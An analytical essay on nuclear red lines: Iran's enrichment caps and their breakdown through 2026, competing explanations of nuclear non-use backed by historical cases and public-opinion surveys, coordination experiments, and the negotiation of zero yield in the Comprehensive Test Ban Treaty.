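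The enrichment caps also left room for honest mistakes, since Iran had no need to run close to 3.67% or 300 kg. Inspectors reported no breach of either cap for more than three years. In 2016 Iran twice exceeded a different cap, the 130-tonne limit on heavy water, which some reactors use. It had 130.9 tonnes in February and 130.1 in November. Iran sent the surplus abroad, and the other parties did not treat the overruns as a crisis. No third, larger overrun followed, as it would have in a salami campaign.

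### Up the scale

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the caps for another year. On 8 May 2019 it announced that it would give them up in stages 60 days apart unless the remaining parties found a way to offset the sanctions. In July it passed the 300 kg limit and then the 3.67% limit.

The table below lists the steps in Iran's enrichment. Its last column shows how many of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, would remain at each level if Iran removed only uranium-238.

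| Level | When Iran began enriching to it after the 2015 agreement | Atoms left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | The agreed cap | 191 |
| 4.5% | July 2019 | 156 |
| 20% | January 2021 | 35 |
| 60% | April 2021 | 12 |
| 90% | No known production | 8 |

The step from 20% to 60% is by far the largest in percentage points, but by the usual engineering measure, uranium at 20% has already had about nine-tenths of the enrichment it needs for a bomb. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how close Iran was to a bomb at each step, and a government that waited for 90% before responding would have been waiting for only a small remaining part of the work.

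American officials objected to Iran's first steps. In *The new red line on Iran will fail*, Brewer and Nephew wrote that the Trump administration had begun in 2019 to draw a line against any reduction in the one-year breakout time. They noted in *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* (2019) that the administration was insisting on the limits of an agreement it had left. The line failed, as Brewer and Nephew had predicted, and by December 2021 the breakout time was probably a month or less, according to *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller 2021).

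Iran announced most of these steps, and the two largest followed attacks that it blamed on Israel. In November 2020 an ambush outside Tehran killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons research. The Iranian parliament then passed a law requiring 20% enrichment, which began five weeks later. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran was enriching to 60%.

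A later incident fit the model more closely. In January 2023 inspectors at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near Qom, found uranium particles enriched to 83.7%. Iran said the level had fluctuated by accident while it was adjusting its centrifuges. That can happen, and the IAEA eventually accepted that the evidence was consistent with the explanation. If the permitted level had been zero, Iran could not have offered such an excuse.

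The Biden administration drew no new numerical line. Brewer and Miller quote the president's promise that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon "on my watch" and his envoy's warning about advances that came "too close for comfort". They urged the government to decide which advances it would fight to prevent. Noronha's *Blocking the Breakout* (2024) still called for identifying and declaring a red line, after American intelligence had reported that Iran was better placed to build a bomb if it chose to.

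By then Iran had long passed the point Netanyahu marked on his cartoon. In May 2022 it had about 43 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains roughly 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in the IAEA's measure. No government attacked its enrichment plants from the air for another three years.

### Two different zeros

When talks between the United States and Iran resumed in April 2025, Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran could keep enriching uranium to 3.67%. He reversed himself the next day. By May he was calling enrichment a red line and saying that the United States could not allow even 1% of an enrichment capability. Abbas Araghchi, the Iranian foreign minister, replied that Iran would accept a deal that ruled out nuclear weapons but not one that ruled out enrichment.

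Each side had picked a simple, all-or-nothing limit and could claim that its own was the obvious one, like the two players who confidently write down different numbers. To get around this, some diplomats proposed that several countries jointly own an enrichment plant, but the parties still disagreed over whether it could be in Iran.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations to account for nuclear material. Israel attacked the next day, bombing Natanz and killing military commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American aircraft bombed Natanz, Fordow and a site at Isfahan, hitting Fordow with a type of bomb that Israel did not have. A ceasefire followed two days later. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

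The attack is hard to match to any step on the scale. Iran had been at 60% for four years and had held a bomb's worth for three. Israel said it had evidence of new work on weapons, while the American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that they did not think Iran was building one. The risk of attacking had changed more clearly. In the previous year Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran had armed partly to deter such an attack, and had destroyed much of Iran's air defence. In terms of the model, a response had become less risky, so Israel could act on a long-held suspicion.

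Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. Britain, France and Germany then used the 2015 agreement's "snapback" procedure to restore the United Nations sanctions that the agreement had lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Inspectors later visited some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones, and could no longer say where the 440.9 kg was.

On 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iranian officials had often cited his religious ruling against nuclear weapons as proof that the country would not build them, though Noronha reports that by 2024 some were openly questioning whether the ruling was permanent. Iran and the United States agreed on a ceasefire in April. Inspectors had still not seen Iran's stock of enriched uranium when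 this second war began, so they could not have verified a limit set at any quantity.

### The numbers or the bargain

Supporters of zero enrichment can argue that the caps made all this possible. An Iran with no centrifuges could not have gone from 3.67% to 60% in under two years. The agreement allowed thousands of centrifuges, kept their operators in practice, and would have let most of the limits expire by 2031. It also gave the other parties no natural place to stop Iran once it had passed 3.67%. Nobody was going to start a war over 4.5%, and the other parties had already let Iran reach 20% before it went to 60%.

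The order of events is strong evidence against the idea that small steps wore the caps down. Iran stayed within the enrichment caps for more than three years, including a year after the United States stopped keeping its side of the agreement. Only after the bargain had failed did Iran break the caps, and it did so openly and in stages, saying what it wanted in return for going back. Iran would have had no more reason to keep a zero limit under the same bargain once the sanctions returned. Climbing from zero might have taken longer, though, and that delay is the best argument for having asked for a zero limit.

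The lack of a stopping place mattered more after 2019. Governments that no longer had an agreement needed some point at which Iran would expect them to act, but they never settled on one between 4.5% enrichment and a nuclear test. The most likely candidate was 20%, because the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched from that level upwards and Iran had been careful about its stock of 20% material in 2012. But Iran had also enriched to 20% before without being attacked, which made that level harder to use as a trigger for force.

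The penalties were also badly suited to small steps. Snapback would restore all the United Nations sanctions at once, and the Europeans feared that this would end what remained of the agreement. They opened the formal dispute procedure in January 2020 but waited more than five years before using snapback. A scale of smaller penalties, each tied to a particular breach, would have given them a way to respond when Iran enriched uranium to 4.5%. It might not have changed Iran's course, because the United States was already applying most of the economic pressure available.

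Iran's own small steps brought it no lasting relief from sanctions, and it ended with its plants in ruins. Maass's warning about frequent and brazen steps seems to apply, although Iran might say that it was attacked without having built a bomb and would have been safer with one.

### Looking at intentions instead

Lebovic objects more generally that red lines and caps draw attention away from what matters most, the other government's intentions. Japan and South Korea have more advanced nuclear industries than Iran and by some measures could build a bomb more easily. Nobody threatens to bomb them over this, because nobody thinks they mean to attack anyone. People who expected Iran to use a bomb or to bully its neighbours with one wanted an early line, while those who thought it had little use for a bomb were content with a later one. In his view, the debate over percentages and kilograms was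 mostly a debate about Iran's motives, though neither side said so.

He finds the same pattern in the Cold War. American hawks and doves argued for years about missile numbers and treaty loopholes. The argument faded at the end of the 1980s, when the Soviet Union accepted the elimination of its intermediate-range missiles and let inspectors in. Americans had changed their opinion of Soviet aims, although the structure of Soviet nuclear forces had not changed much.

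The model supports Lebovic up to a point. With a measured limit, the opinions governments already hold can determine how they respond to a breach. A government that starts out thinking there is a 0.45 chance that its rival is an encroacher will raise its estimate to 0.65 after one small overrun, and respond. A government that starts at 0.3 will see the same overrun and do nothing. After a crossing from zero, however, the two governments' estimates are close, at 0.97 and 0.95.

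But governments are not good at reading intentions directly. Lebovic himself recalls that in 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied heavily on their beliefs about what Saddam Hussein wanted and had few inspectors' reports to correct them. A limit with inspections at least produces evidence that a mistaken government has to explain away, but governments can still draw different conclusions from it. In the spring of 2025 Israel and the American intelligence agencies both had the IAEA's figures but disagreed about whether Iran was building a bomb.

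## Does nuclear non-use rest on the line or on fear of retaliation?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This record is the best evidence that an all-or-none line can last, but it is a single case with several possible causes. If governments held back because the line was conspicuous, negotiators could hope to draw equally conspicuous lines elsewhere. But governments may have held back because they feared retaliation, or because the weapons were of little use in the wars they were fighting. In that case, a clear line around some other technology might restrain nobody.

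### Taboo, tradition or fear

The American political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that moral aversion sustains non-use. Schwartz (2024) explains that a taboo in her sense is unconditional, so leaders find a nuclear strike too loathsome even to consider. Tannenwald thinks the taboo works through leaders' own consciences, opinion at home and opinion abroad. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) points out that this can be tested, because if people hold a real taboo, changing what would be gained or lost by breaking it should not easily change their view that it is wrong.

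T. V. Paul, another political scientist, prefers the word "tradition". In his account, leaders hold back mostly out of prudence, because a nuclear strike would ruin their country's reputation and set a precedent for others. A leader can weigh those consequences and might accept them if enough were at stake.

A simpler explanation, which needs neither morals nor reputation, is that nuclear powers have not used nuclear weapons on each other because the victim could strike back. On this account, they have not used them on weaker enemies because there was little worth hitting, conventional weapons were good enough, or the enemy had a nuclear-armed ally.

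All of these explanations predict peace between nuclear powers, but they make different predictions about wars in which the enemy cannot retaliate. The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* describes restraint in those wars as the best evidence that a norm exists.

| Explanation | What leaders should do if the enemy cannot retaliate | What would count against it |
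|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Rule out a strike without weighing it | Serious discussion of a strike |
| Tradition | Weigh a strike and reject it because of allies and precedent | Rejection on military grounds alone |
| Deterrence or lack of need | Strike if it would help and nobody else would respond | Restraint when a strike would help and carry little risk |

### Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan

The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb less than a year before the Korean War began, and could do little harm to the American mainland. In November 1950, with Chinese armies driving the Americans south, President Truman told reporters that using the bomb was under active consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead against using it. Schwartz cites Paul's finding that Truman was reluctant to use the bomb because he feared how other states, especially allies,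 would react. A State Department official, John Emmerson, warned in a classified memo of a "disastrous loss of confidence" in Western Europe.

These are worries about reputation, and they show that officials were considering a strike. Schelling could not recall anybody in the American government or public caring much, at that stage, about preserving a tradition of non-use. The United States also had military reasons for restraint. It had only about 300 bombs in 1950 and wanted them for a possible war with the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in response to a strike. Korea is therefore evidence against an early taboo, but it fits both of the other explanations.

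Even Dulles, who wanted to abolish the distinction between nuclear and other weapons, thought that using nuclear weapons over a new Berlin blockade "would surely cost us our allies". He had no moral objection to using them, so the fear of losing allies alone restrained him.

In 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson and three colleagues studied the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam for the Pentagon. They found no decisive advantage in using them against troops scattered through forests. They warned that if the Soviet Union or China gave such weapons to the other side, crowded American bases would make excellent targets. They expected almost every government outside Thailand and Laos to condemn a nuclear strike, and thought Japan might abandon its treaty obligations. Any one of these arguments might have been enough, so we cannot tell from the report which of them kept the weapons out of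 Vietnam.

President Nixon later wrote that a nuclear strike in Vietnam would have caused "domestic and international uproar", but he did think about it. On a White House tape from April 1972, he told his adviser Henry Kissinger that he would rather use the nuclear bomb, and Kissinger replied that this would be too much. Nixon may have been talking for effect, but it is hard to call using nuclear weapons unthinkable when the president was raising the idea.

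The Soviet war in Afghanistan fits the taboo explanation better. The Afghan resistance had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union faced a long and humiliating defeat. Schelling never came across any public discussion of a Soviet nuclear strike, and believed that it "wouldn't even have been thought of". But there were also practical reasons against a strike. Guerrillas in mountain valleys were as poor a target as guerrillas in a forest, and Afghanistan was on the Soviet border. The lack of public discussion is also weak evidence of what Soviet generals discussed in private.

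The war in Ukraine is a harder test because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and no ally with a treaty duty to fight for it. Russia made nuclear threats while losing ground in 2022 but did not carry them out. Costlow (2024), in *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, suggests that a nuclear strike could bring the United States into the war, damage Russia's relations with China and India, and make a settlement harder to reach. He doubts that morality would be a major factor for Russian or Chinese leaders. If he is right, Russia's restraint is evidence that reputation and deterrence by outsiders discourage nuclear use, but he reasoned from Russia's interests rather than Russian records.

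The historical cases count most against the strict version of the taboo, because American leaders repeatedly discussed nuclear strikes. The cases don't help much in choosing between the other explanations, because in every case the weapons had doubtful military value and someone other than the target might have responded.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by asking people about invented wars in which a nuclear strike would be useful and retaliation impossible. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a secret al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on an atomic bomb. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. Fewer than one in five respondents preferred the nuclear attack when both options had a 90% chance of success, but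 about half did when the conventional attack had only a 45% chance.

If respondents had seen no difference between the weapons, they would have split about evenly in the first version, so the line had some effect. But many were willing to cross it for better odds, which a taboo should prevent. Those who opposed the strike seemed to do so mainly because it might encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

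In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino tested support for nuclear strikes with far more victims. According to Stanford News (2017), their July 2015 survey asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine that Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, in which case 20,000 Americans would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan reported that 60% approved of the bombing if it killed 100,000 civilians, and almost 60% approved if it killed two million.

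War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* notes that respondents preferred the bomb to the ground war at 100,000 deaths but not at two million. Many people would therefore have approved of a president's decision to strike that they would not have made themselves. In another version, the United States could have ended the war by letting Ayatollah Khamenei stay on as a spiritual leader. More than 40% were still willing to kill 100,000 Iranians to prevent that, so saving soldiers cannot have been their only motive.

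The largest recent follow-up is *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports surveys of 2,957 American adults in September and October 2024. The researchers kept the scenario of a war with Iran but varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued. In all but one version, using the bomb would prevent all of those deaths.

| Expected American deaths in the ground war | Prefer a strike killing 100,000 | Prefer a strike killing 2 million |
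|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Across the whole study, respondents chose the ground war about 70% of the time. Restraint appears higher than in 2015, but the two samples are not directly comparable because the respondents in this study were paid volunteers from an online panel, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

When expected American losses were below 8,000, a twentyfold difference in Iranian deaths hardly affected the answers. The researchers attribute this to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. The result also fits Schelling's view that people judge a nuclear strike by its kind, not its size.

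But the next stage of the survey counts against him. Respondents who had seen only the two-million strike now saw the smaller one beside it, along with the ground war. Total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0%, and 169 people who had rejected the larger strike chose the smaller one. One respondent, explaining their choice, called it "kind of like a bargain". Anyone committed to "no nuclear weapons" would have rejected both strikes. In the group that started with the smaller strike, adding the larger one left total support almost unchanged, at about 32%. A planner trying to persuade a reluctant president might therefore have more success by showing him a terrible option first and a smaller one afterwards.

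In four surveys in 2021, three in the United States and one in India, Schwartz varied which country carried out a hypothetical nuclear strike. He found no significant difference in support between a strike by the respondent's own government and the same strike by an ally or partner, although he had expected less support for strikes by allies. Respondents were less favourable to strikes by unfriendly countries such as Russia or Pakistan, but American respondents also disliked conventional attacks by Russia more than conventional attacks by their own side. In Lawfare, he puts support for nuclear use at 37 to 54%, even for foreign strikes, but cautions that none of the targets had nuclear weapons.

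Survey respondents are more cautious about using nuclear weapons when the target can retaliate. Schwartz cites work by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, who found that Russians were more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than a conventional one in a war with NATO. Lauren Sukin found that majorities in the United States and South Korea opposed nuclear first use when the enemy was Russia or North Korea. Fear of retaliation would produce this pattern, though moral aversion could account for some of it.

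In 2025 Sagan and Valentino tested which arguments against a nuclear strike still reduce support for it after people read counterarguments. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, a warning that American use would set a precedent for others did. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects. This supports Paul's explanation over Tannenwald's, at least for the American public, and matches what opponents of the strike told the researchers in 2013.

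### From the public to a president

The Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes Sagan and Valentino's conclusion that public opinion is unlikely to be "a serious constraint on any president" considering a strike. The surveys support that conclusion for the wars they describe, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a president would want to strike.

A survey respondent answers in a few minutes, risks nothing, and is told by the researchers what the bomb will do, whereas a president would have to guess whether it would end the war. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery also criticised the Iran survey for offering only a choice between a nuclear strike and a costly ground war, since a real government would have other options. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal International Organization, makes a wider objection, calling the evidence from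 this kind of research impressive but "theoretically problematic" as a guide to why states have refrained from nuclear use.

There is less evidence about officials than about the public. Reid Pauly studied the records of formerly classified American wargames, in which players avoided nuclear weapons partly because they expected "world revulsion". The players were closer to the real decision than survey respondents are, but they were still playing a game. In an experiment, members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when they learned that the public supported it. If American leaders respond the same way, public approval of a strike would remove one restraint on them without giving them a reason to strike.

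The 2026 article counted how many of eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, each respondent held. Those with five or more were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those with one or none. If presidents vary as much as respondents do, the strength of the line could depend a good deal on who is in office.

Schwartz's results raise a problem for the reputational explanation, because they suggest that leaders from Truman onwards overestimated how strongly allied publics would object to an American strike. Opinion in the 1950s may have been different. Even if those leaders were wrong, their fear of losing allies still restrained them. That fear would have less effect on a leader who had read the surveys and believed them.

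### Focal points when money is at stake

Schelling's puzzles suggested that people can find a common line without talking, but his samples were small and informal. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published a more careful version in 1994. One group of 88 students answered questions any way they liked. A second group of 90 answered the same questions but earned money for matching an unseen partner. Asked to name a boy, 9% of the first group and 50% of the second wrote "John". Asked to name a day of the year, 6% of the first group and 44% of the second chose Christmas Day.

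The second group therefore looked for the answer that a partner would also look for, as Schelling had said they would, rather than just writing down the first thing that came to mind.

Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich (2008) then tested the effect of slightly unequal rewards. Two players each chose X or Y without communicating, and both won money if they chose the same letter. When each stood to win $5 either way, 76% chose X, which gives two randomly paired players a 64% chance of matching. The experimenters then added ten cents to one player's prize for matching on X and to the other's for matching on Y. Most players now chose the letter that favoured their partner, and the chance of a match fell to 38%, below the 50% they would have got by tossing coins.

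Almost any limit on weapons gives one side a larger relative advantage than the ten cents in five dollars in this experiment. In the Cold War, a rule of "no nuclear weapons" favoured the Soviet side, which had the larger conventional army in Europe, and NATO refused to promise that it would not use nuclear weapons first. Judging by the experiment alone, one would not expect the line to have survived.

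But these players had one attempt, no history and no way of talking. Governments have watched each other leave nuclear weapons unused for decades, so a leader no longer has to guess which line the others have in mind. In a later experiment, Andrea Isoni and colleagues (2013) also found that obvious cues can still help people divide unequal prizes. The laboratory results are most relevant when a limit is new, no practice exists and each side would prefer a different line. We can learn little from them about why governments respect a limit that is already 80 years old.

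### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a different problem, in which a group must do enough to avoid a catastrophe. In experiments they published in 2012, groups of ten students could contribute to a common fund after exchanging proposals and pledges. If the total fell short of a threshold, everybody lost a large part of their money. Most groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. When they knew only that the threshold lay in a wide range, contributions collapsed and almost every group failed.

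A simplified version shows why. Suppose each token costs its giver 1 unit, and each of the ten players loses 15 if the total is below 150. If the others have given 149, the last token saves its giver 15. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 101 to 200. Within that range, one more token reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to the giver, less than the token costs. It is worth 1.5 to the ten players together, so the group would gain if everybody gave more, but each player does better by giving less.

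In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Groups still tended to succeed when it was narrow and fail when it was wide.

They designed the game with climate change in mind, and it applies only partly to weapons. As in the game, the threshold is uncertain, because nobody knows how many nuclear weapons two countries could use before a limited war became a general one. But if the loss in the example were 150 instead of 15, each extra token would be worth 1.5 to its giver, so uncertainty would no longer discourage giving. Nuclear war is a loss of that larger kind, and a leader who takes a dangerous step bears much of the risk himself. Uncertainty about where the danger starts may therefore make leaders more careful about using nuclear weapons.

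The result is more worrying for agreements among many parties when each can add a little to a shared danger and keep the benefit for itself. Negotiators can set a precise limit, but if experts disagree about where the real danger lies, each party can tell itself that exceeding the limit slightly will probably make no difference.

### Would a small nuclear war stay small?

If leaders stopped believing that a small nuclear strike leads to a large war, the nuclear line would lose part of its support, whatever its moral standing.

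Some analysts think the belief is wrong. Keay and Peters (2025), in *Learning to Love the Bomb?*, argue that both sides would still want to avoid mutual destruction after the first strike, so they could spare each other's leaders and cities and aim at military targets. Costlow similarly sees no logical reason why fear of a general nuclear war, if it restrains leaders before the first explosion, should stop restraining them afterwards. For the war to stay limited, he argues, both sides must believe that this is possible and prefer it to a general war, and at least one must be able to convince the other that it does. Their armed forces must also still be able to carry out controlled orders.

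Schelling was less certain about escalation than his writing on the nuclear line might suggest. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, describes a memo by Schelling on the Berlin crisis that reached President Kennedy in July 1961. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should use them to frighten the Soviet leadership with the risk of general war, with the destruction of targets incidental. Keay and Peters quote a later remark in which he doubted that a regional nuclear war would grow into a large intercontinental one.

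Nitze thought the plan was "a mug's game". If the Americans used three weapons, he said, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side struck first with everything to gain the advantage. Gavin adds that the Soviets might have mistaken a demonstration for the start of a full attack. Costlow's conditions don't remove this danger, because both governments could want a limited war and still misread each other's actions.

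Keay and Peters concede that nobody has ever fought a limited nuclear war, so any conclusion about one is provisional.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would come from the records of a war in which a nuclear strike offered a clear military advantage, the enemy had no powerful allies, and the attacker's own allies did not much care. If nobody proposed a strike, or if those who did met with disgust, that would support the taboo. If the leaders worked through the likely reactions abroad and decided against a strike because of them, that would support Paul. No known case meets all the conditions, but Soviet papers on Afghanistan and Russian papers on Ukraine would help if they became available.

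Small, accurate warheads may provide a better test. Keay and Peters cite research suggesting that a five-kiloton warhead accurate to about 50 metres could destroy a hardened missile shelter without much fallout. Such a weapon would remove several of the practical objections to a strike but still be unmistakably nuclear. If governments that have these warheads still don't use them against enemies who cannot retaliate, even where conventional bombs have failed, a lack of military usefulness will no longer explain the restraint. The American attack on Fordow in June 2025 doesn't settle this, because the United States had a conventional bomb that it expected to work.

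Researchers could also run the survey experiments on serving officials. They could keep deaths and the odds of success equal and vary only the risk of retaliation, the reaction of allies or the danger of setting a precedent. The answers would still be hypothetical, but they would come from people whose views matter more in a crisis.

The aftermath of a nuclear strike would be stronger evidence than any of this. Schelling could imagine other governments being so horrified that they avoided the weapons more strictly than before, as one would expect from a moral taboo. He could also imagine them treating the weapons as usable once the long record of non-use was broken, in which case the record itself had done much to prevent their use.

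## Zero or a small allowance: nuclear tests and intermediate-range missiles

Twice in the late twentieth century, governments negotiating a nuclear agreement considered a small allowance but chose zero. In 1987 the Soviet Union and the United States gave up the 100 intermediate-range warheads each had planned to keep. In 1995 and 1996 the five recognised nuclear powers gave up the very small test explosions they had hoped to exempt from the test ban. Both decisions seem to support all-or-none lines, but the reasons were mixed, and only one of the two agreements survives.

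### The tests that each power wanted to keep

Talks on the test ban began at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in January 1994. Arnett writes in *The comprehensive nuclear test ban* that every participant agreed the ban should have no threshold, but all five nuclear powers wanted to keep open the option of hydronuclear experiments. These experiments use chemical explosives to squeeze plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction barely starts. Cochran and Paine (1995) explain in *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions* that the core may melt but does not get hot enough to explode like a bomb. The nuclear energy released is typically no more than that of a few pounds of TNT.

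The five powers met privately to agree on a list of "activities not prohibited", but they had very different ideas of what counted as a small explosion. The allowances in the table below come from *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report by Acronym, a British disarmament group that followed the talks. The last column gives Cochran and Paine's account of what weapons designers could learn from explosions of each size.

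| Country | Reported allowance (TNT equivalent) | What tests of that size can teach |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg | Whether a warhead is safe in an accident; how a chain reaction starts |
| Britain | 40–50 kg | The same, from fewer tests |
| Russia | Up to 10 tons | How to build lighter fission warheads |
| France | 100–300 tons | Whether fusion begins as planned in a new warhead |

The Russian figure is more than 5,000 times the American one, and the highest French figure is more than 160,000 times the American one. The talks were private, so these figures come from reports of what governments wanted, not from published positions. Arnett, for example, links France to tests of up to 200 tonnes.

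The American figure, four pounds, came from a safety standard. If the explosive in an American warhead goes off by accident at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds must be less than one in a million. The number was therefore familiar to American weapons engineers, but the other four governments had no reason to find it obvious. A laboratory could also have easily broken a four-pound limit by accident, and its rivals would have found it hard to tell the accident from cheating. Cochran and Paine note that some of the 88 safety tests the United States had acknowledged exceeded four pounds by tens or hundreds of tons.

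China's position is less clear. Officially it opposed any threshold and proposed to ban any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy". But Dorsey (2010), in *The CTBT and Zero Yield*, a briefing from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, states that "China argued for several hundred tons". Both can be true if China's demand was conditional. In April 1995 Cochran and Paine wrote that China was said to favour substantial tests only if the treaty had a threshold, and Acronym reported much the same a year later. Dorsey's slide, written 15 years after the event, omits this condition.

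The condition also makes sense because China thought it was worse than its rivals at using data from tiny tests in computer models of full-sized explosions. A four-pound allowance would have helped the Americans most, so China could prefer a limit of zero to one of four pounds, and a limit of several hundred tons to either. China's version of zero also had a large exception, since for most of the talks it wanted to permit peaceful nuclear explosions.

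### The summer of 1995

A small allowance could easily have ended up in the treaty. Johnson's history of the negotiations, *Unfinished Business* (2009), reports that in July 1994 many negotiators would have accepted hydronuclear experiments to get a quick agreement. They wanted the test ban before a spring 1995 conference where governments had to decide whether to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). But the five powers could not agree on how large the allowance should be, and France and China were in no hurry.

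In May 1995 the NPT review conference extended the treaty indefinitely, and the five nuclear powers promised "utmost restraint" on testing until a comprehensive test ban took effect. China exploded a bomb within days. In June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight tests in the South Pacific, ending a pause that had lasted since 1992. The Pentagon then pressed for the test ban treaty to allow explosions equivalent to up to 500 tons of TNT. Robert Bell, who handled arms control for the White House, saw that figure as a way to end the dispute among the five powers.

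The non-nuclear governments had become much less accommodating. According to a summary quoted by Johnson, the mood in Geneva in late June was that the nuclear powers would have to choose between a test ban and continued testing because "they will not now get both". Demonstrators protested outside French embassies, and shoppers in Germany, Japan and Australia boycotted French wine. Chirac reportedly complained to an aide that nobody had told him it was the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima.

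On 10 August France accepted Australia's proposed wording, a ban on "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The next day President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban". Acronym thought it unclear whether France had meant zero or only lowering the permitted yield to a few kilograms, but France confirmed on 16 August that it meant zero. Britain had no test site of its own and relied on the American one in Nevada, so it had little choice but to follow, which it did on 14 September.

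Russia and China took longer to accept zero yield. In October, with Boris Yeltsin beside him, Clinton announced that he and Yeltsin both supported it, but the Russian delegation did not formally accept it until 14 May 1996. In March 1996 China agreed to drop its phrase about releasing nuclear energy, on the understanding that the Australian wording already meant zero yield. The treaty opened for signature that September.

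### Why zero won

Johnson gives most of the credit to the public. Campaigners collected more than 35,000 letters and messages to the American government in under two months, and 137 members of Congress signed letters supporting zero. She argues that public anger at the French tests, rather than the tests themselves, moved Clinton. She had run Greenpeace's test-ban campaign until 1992 and reported on the talks for Acronym, so she had reason to think well of campaigners. But the timing supports her, since the 500-ton proposal was still under consideration in June and had been dropped by the middle of August. Protest had less effect on the French programme, since France carried out six of its eight planned tests before stopping in January 1996.

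Clinton also had technical advice that tests below a kiloton would do little to keep existing warheads safe. It came from a study that the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had commissioned from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government. The report became public on 4 August. Johnson thinks O'Leary used such arguments to defend a choice she had made mainly on principle.

Several countries feared that an allowance would favour the states with the most advanced laboratories. China worried about the United States, while Egypt and Iran worried about Israel, which some scientists believed could already do hydronuclear tests in a laboratory. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican diplomat who chaired the first year of talks, complained that advanced countries give up a technology once they no longer need it and then ban it for everyone else. The fear of favouring advanced laboratories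 was an especially strong objection to a four-pound allowance, because many delegations believed that American scientists could extract a lot of design information even from tests that small.

But zero did not remove the advantage, because the countries that gave up small tests first were those best able to do without them. Clinton attached six conditions to his decision, including well-funded laboratories and a large programme to study warheads without exploding them. France had used its last tests to improve its computer simulations. In November 1995 the US Department of Energy announced experiments with plutonium that would stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and several non-aligned governments protested. India later rejected the treaty as discriminatory.

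Schelling's idea of a focal point explains the choice of zero fairly well, but not its timing. Zero had been the most conspicuous number since 1994, yet five governments haggled for a year and a half without settling on it. They could not agree on any other number either. China would not accept four pounds, and the non-nuclear countries would not accept hundreds of tons. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes Clinton's choice as one between true zero and a much higher level, which posed the problem of "how high?" No figure between the two stood out. The lack of a shared number had already ruled out a small allowance, and protest probably decided the matter by making the higher level too damaging politically.

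### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union had more experience with a measured limit on tests. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, they agreed not to conduct underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They could still develop most kinds of warhead under this limit. Neither side ratified the treaty for 16 years, but from 1976 both said they would observe it.

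Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the negotiators recorded an understanding that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations. Either side could still ask for consultations about them. The allowance was sensible, but it depended on being able to tell a slight breach from a serious one.

Each country estimated the other's yields from the shock waves. For the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, seismologists came to use a formula close to this one:

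magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A 150-kiloton test should register a magnitude of about 6.1. Because magnitude rises by only 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. If an analyst's formula gives magnitudes 0.2 too low for each yield, a 150-kiloton test will look like one of about 280 kilotons, since 10 to the power 0.2/0.75 is about 1.85.

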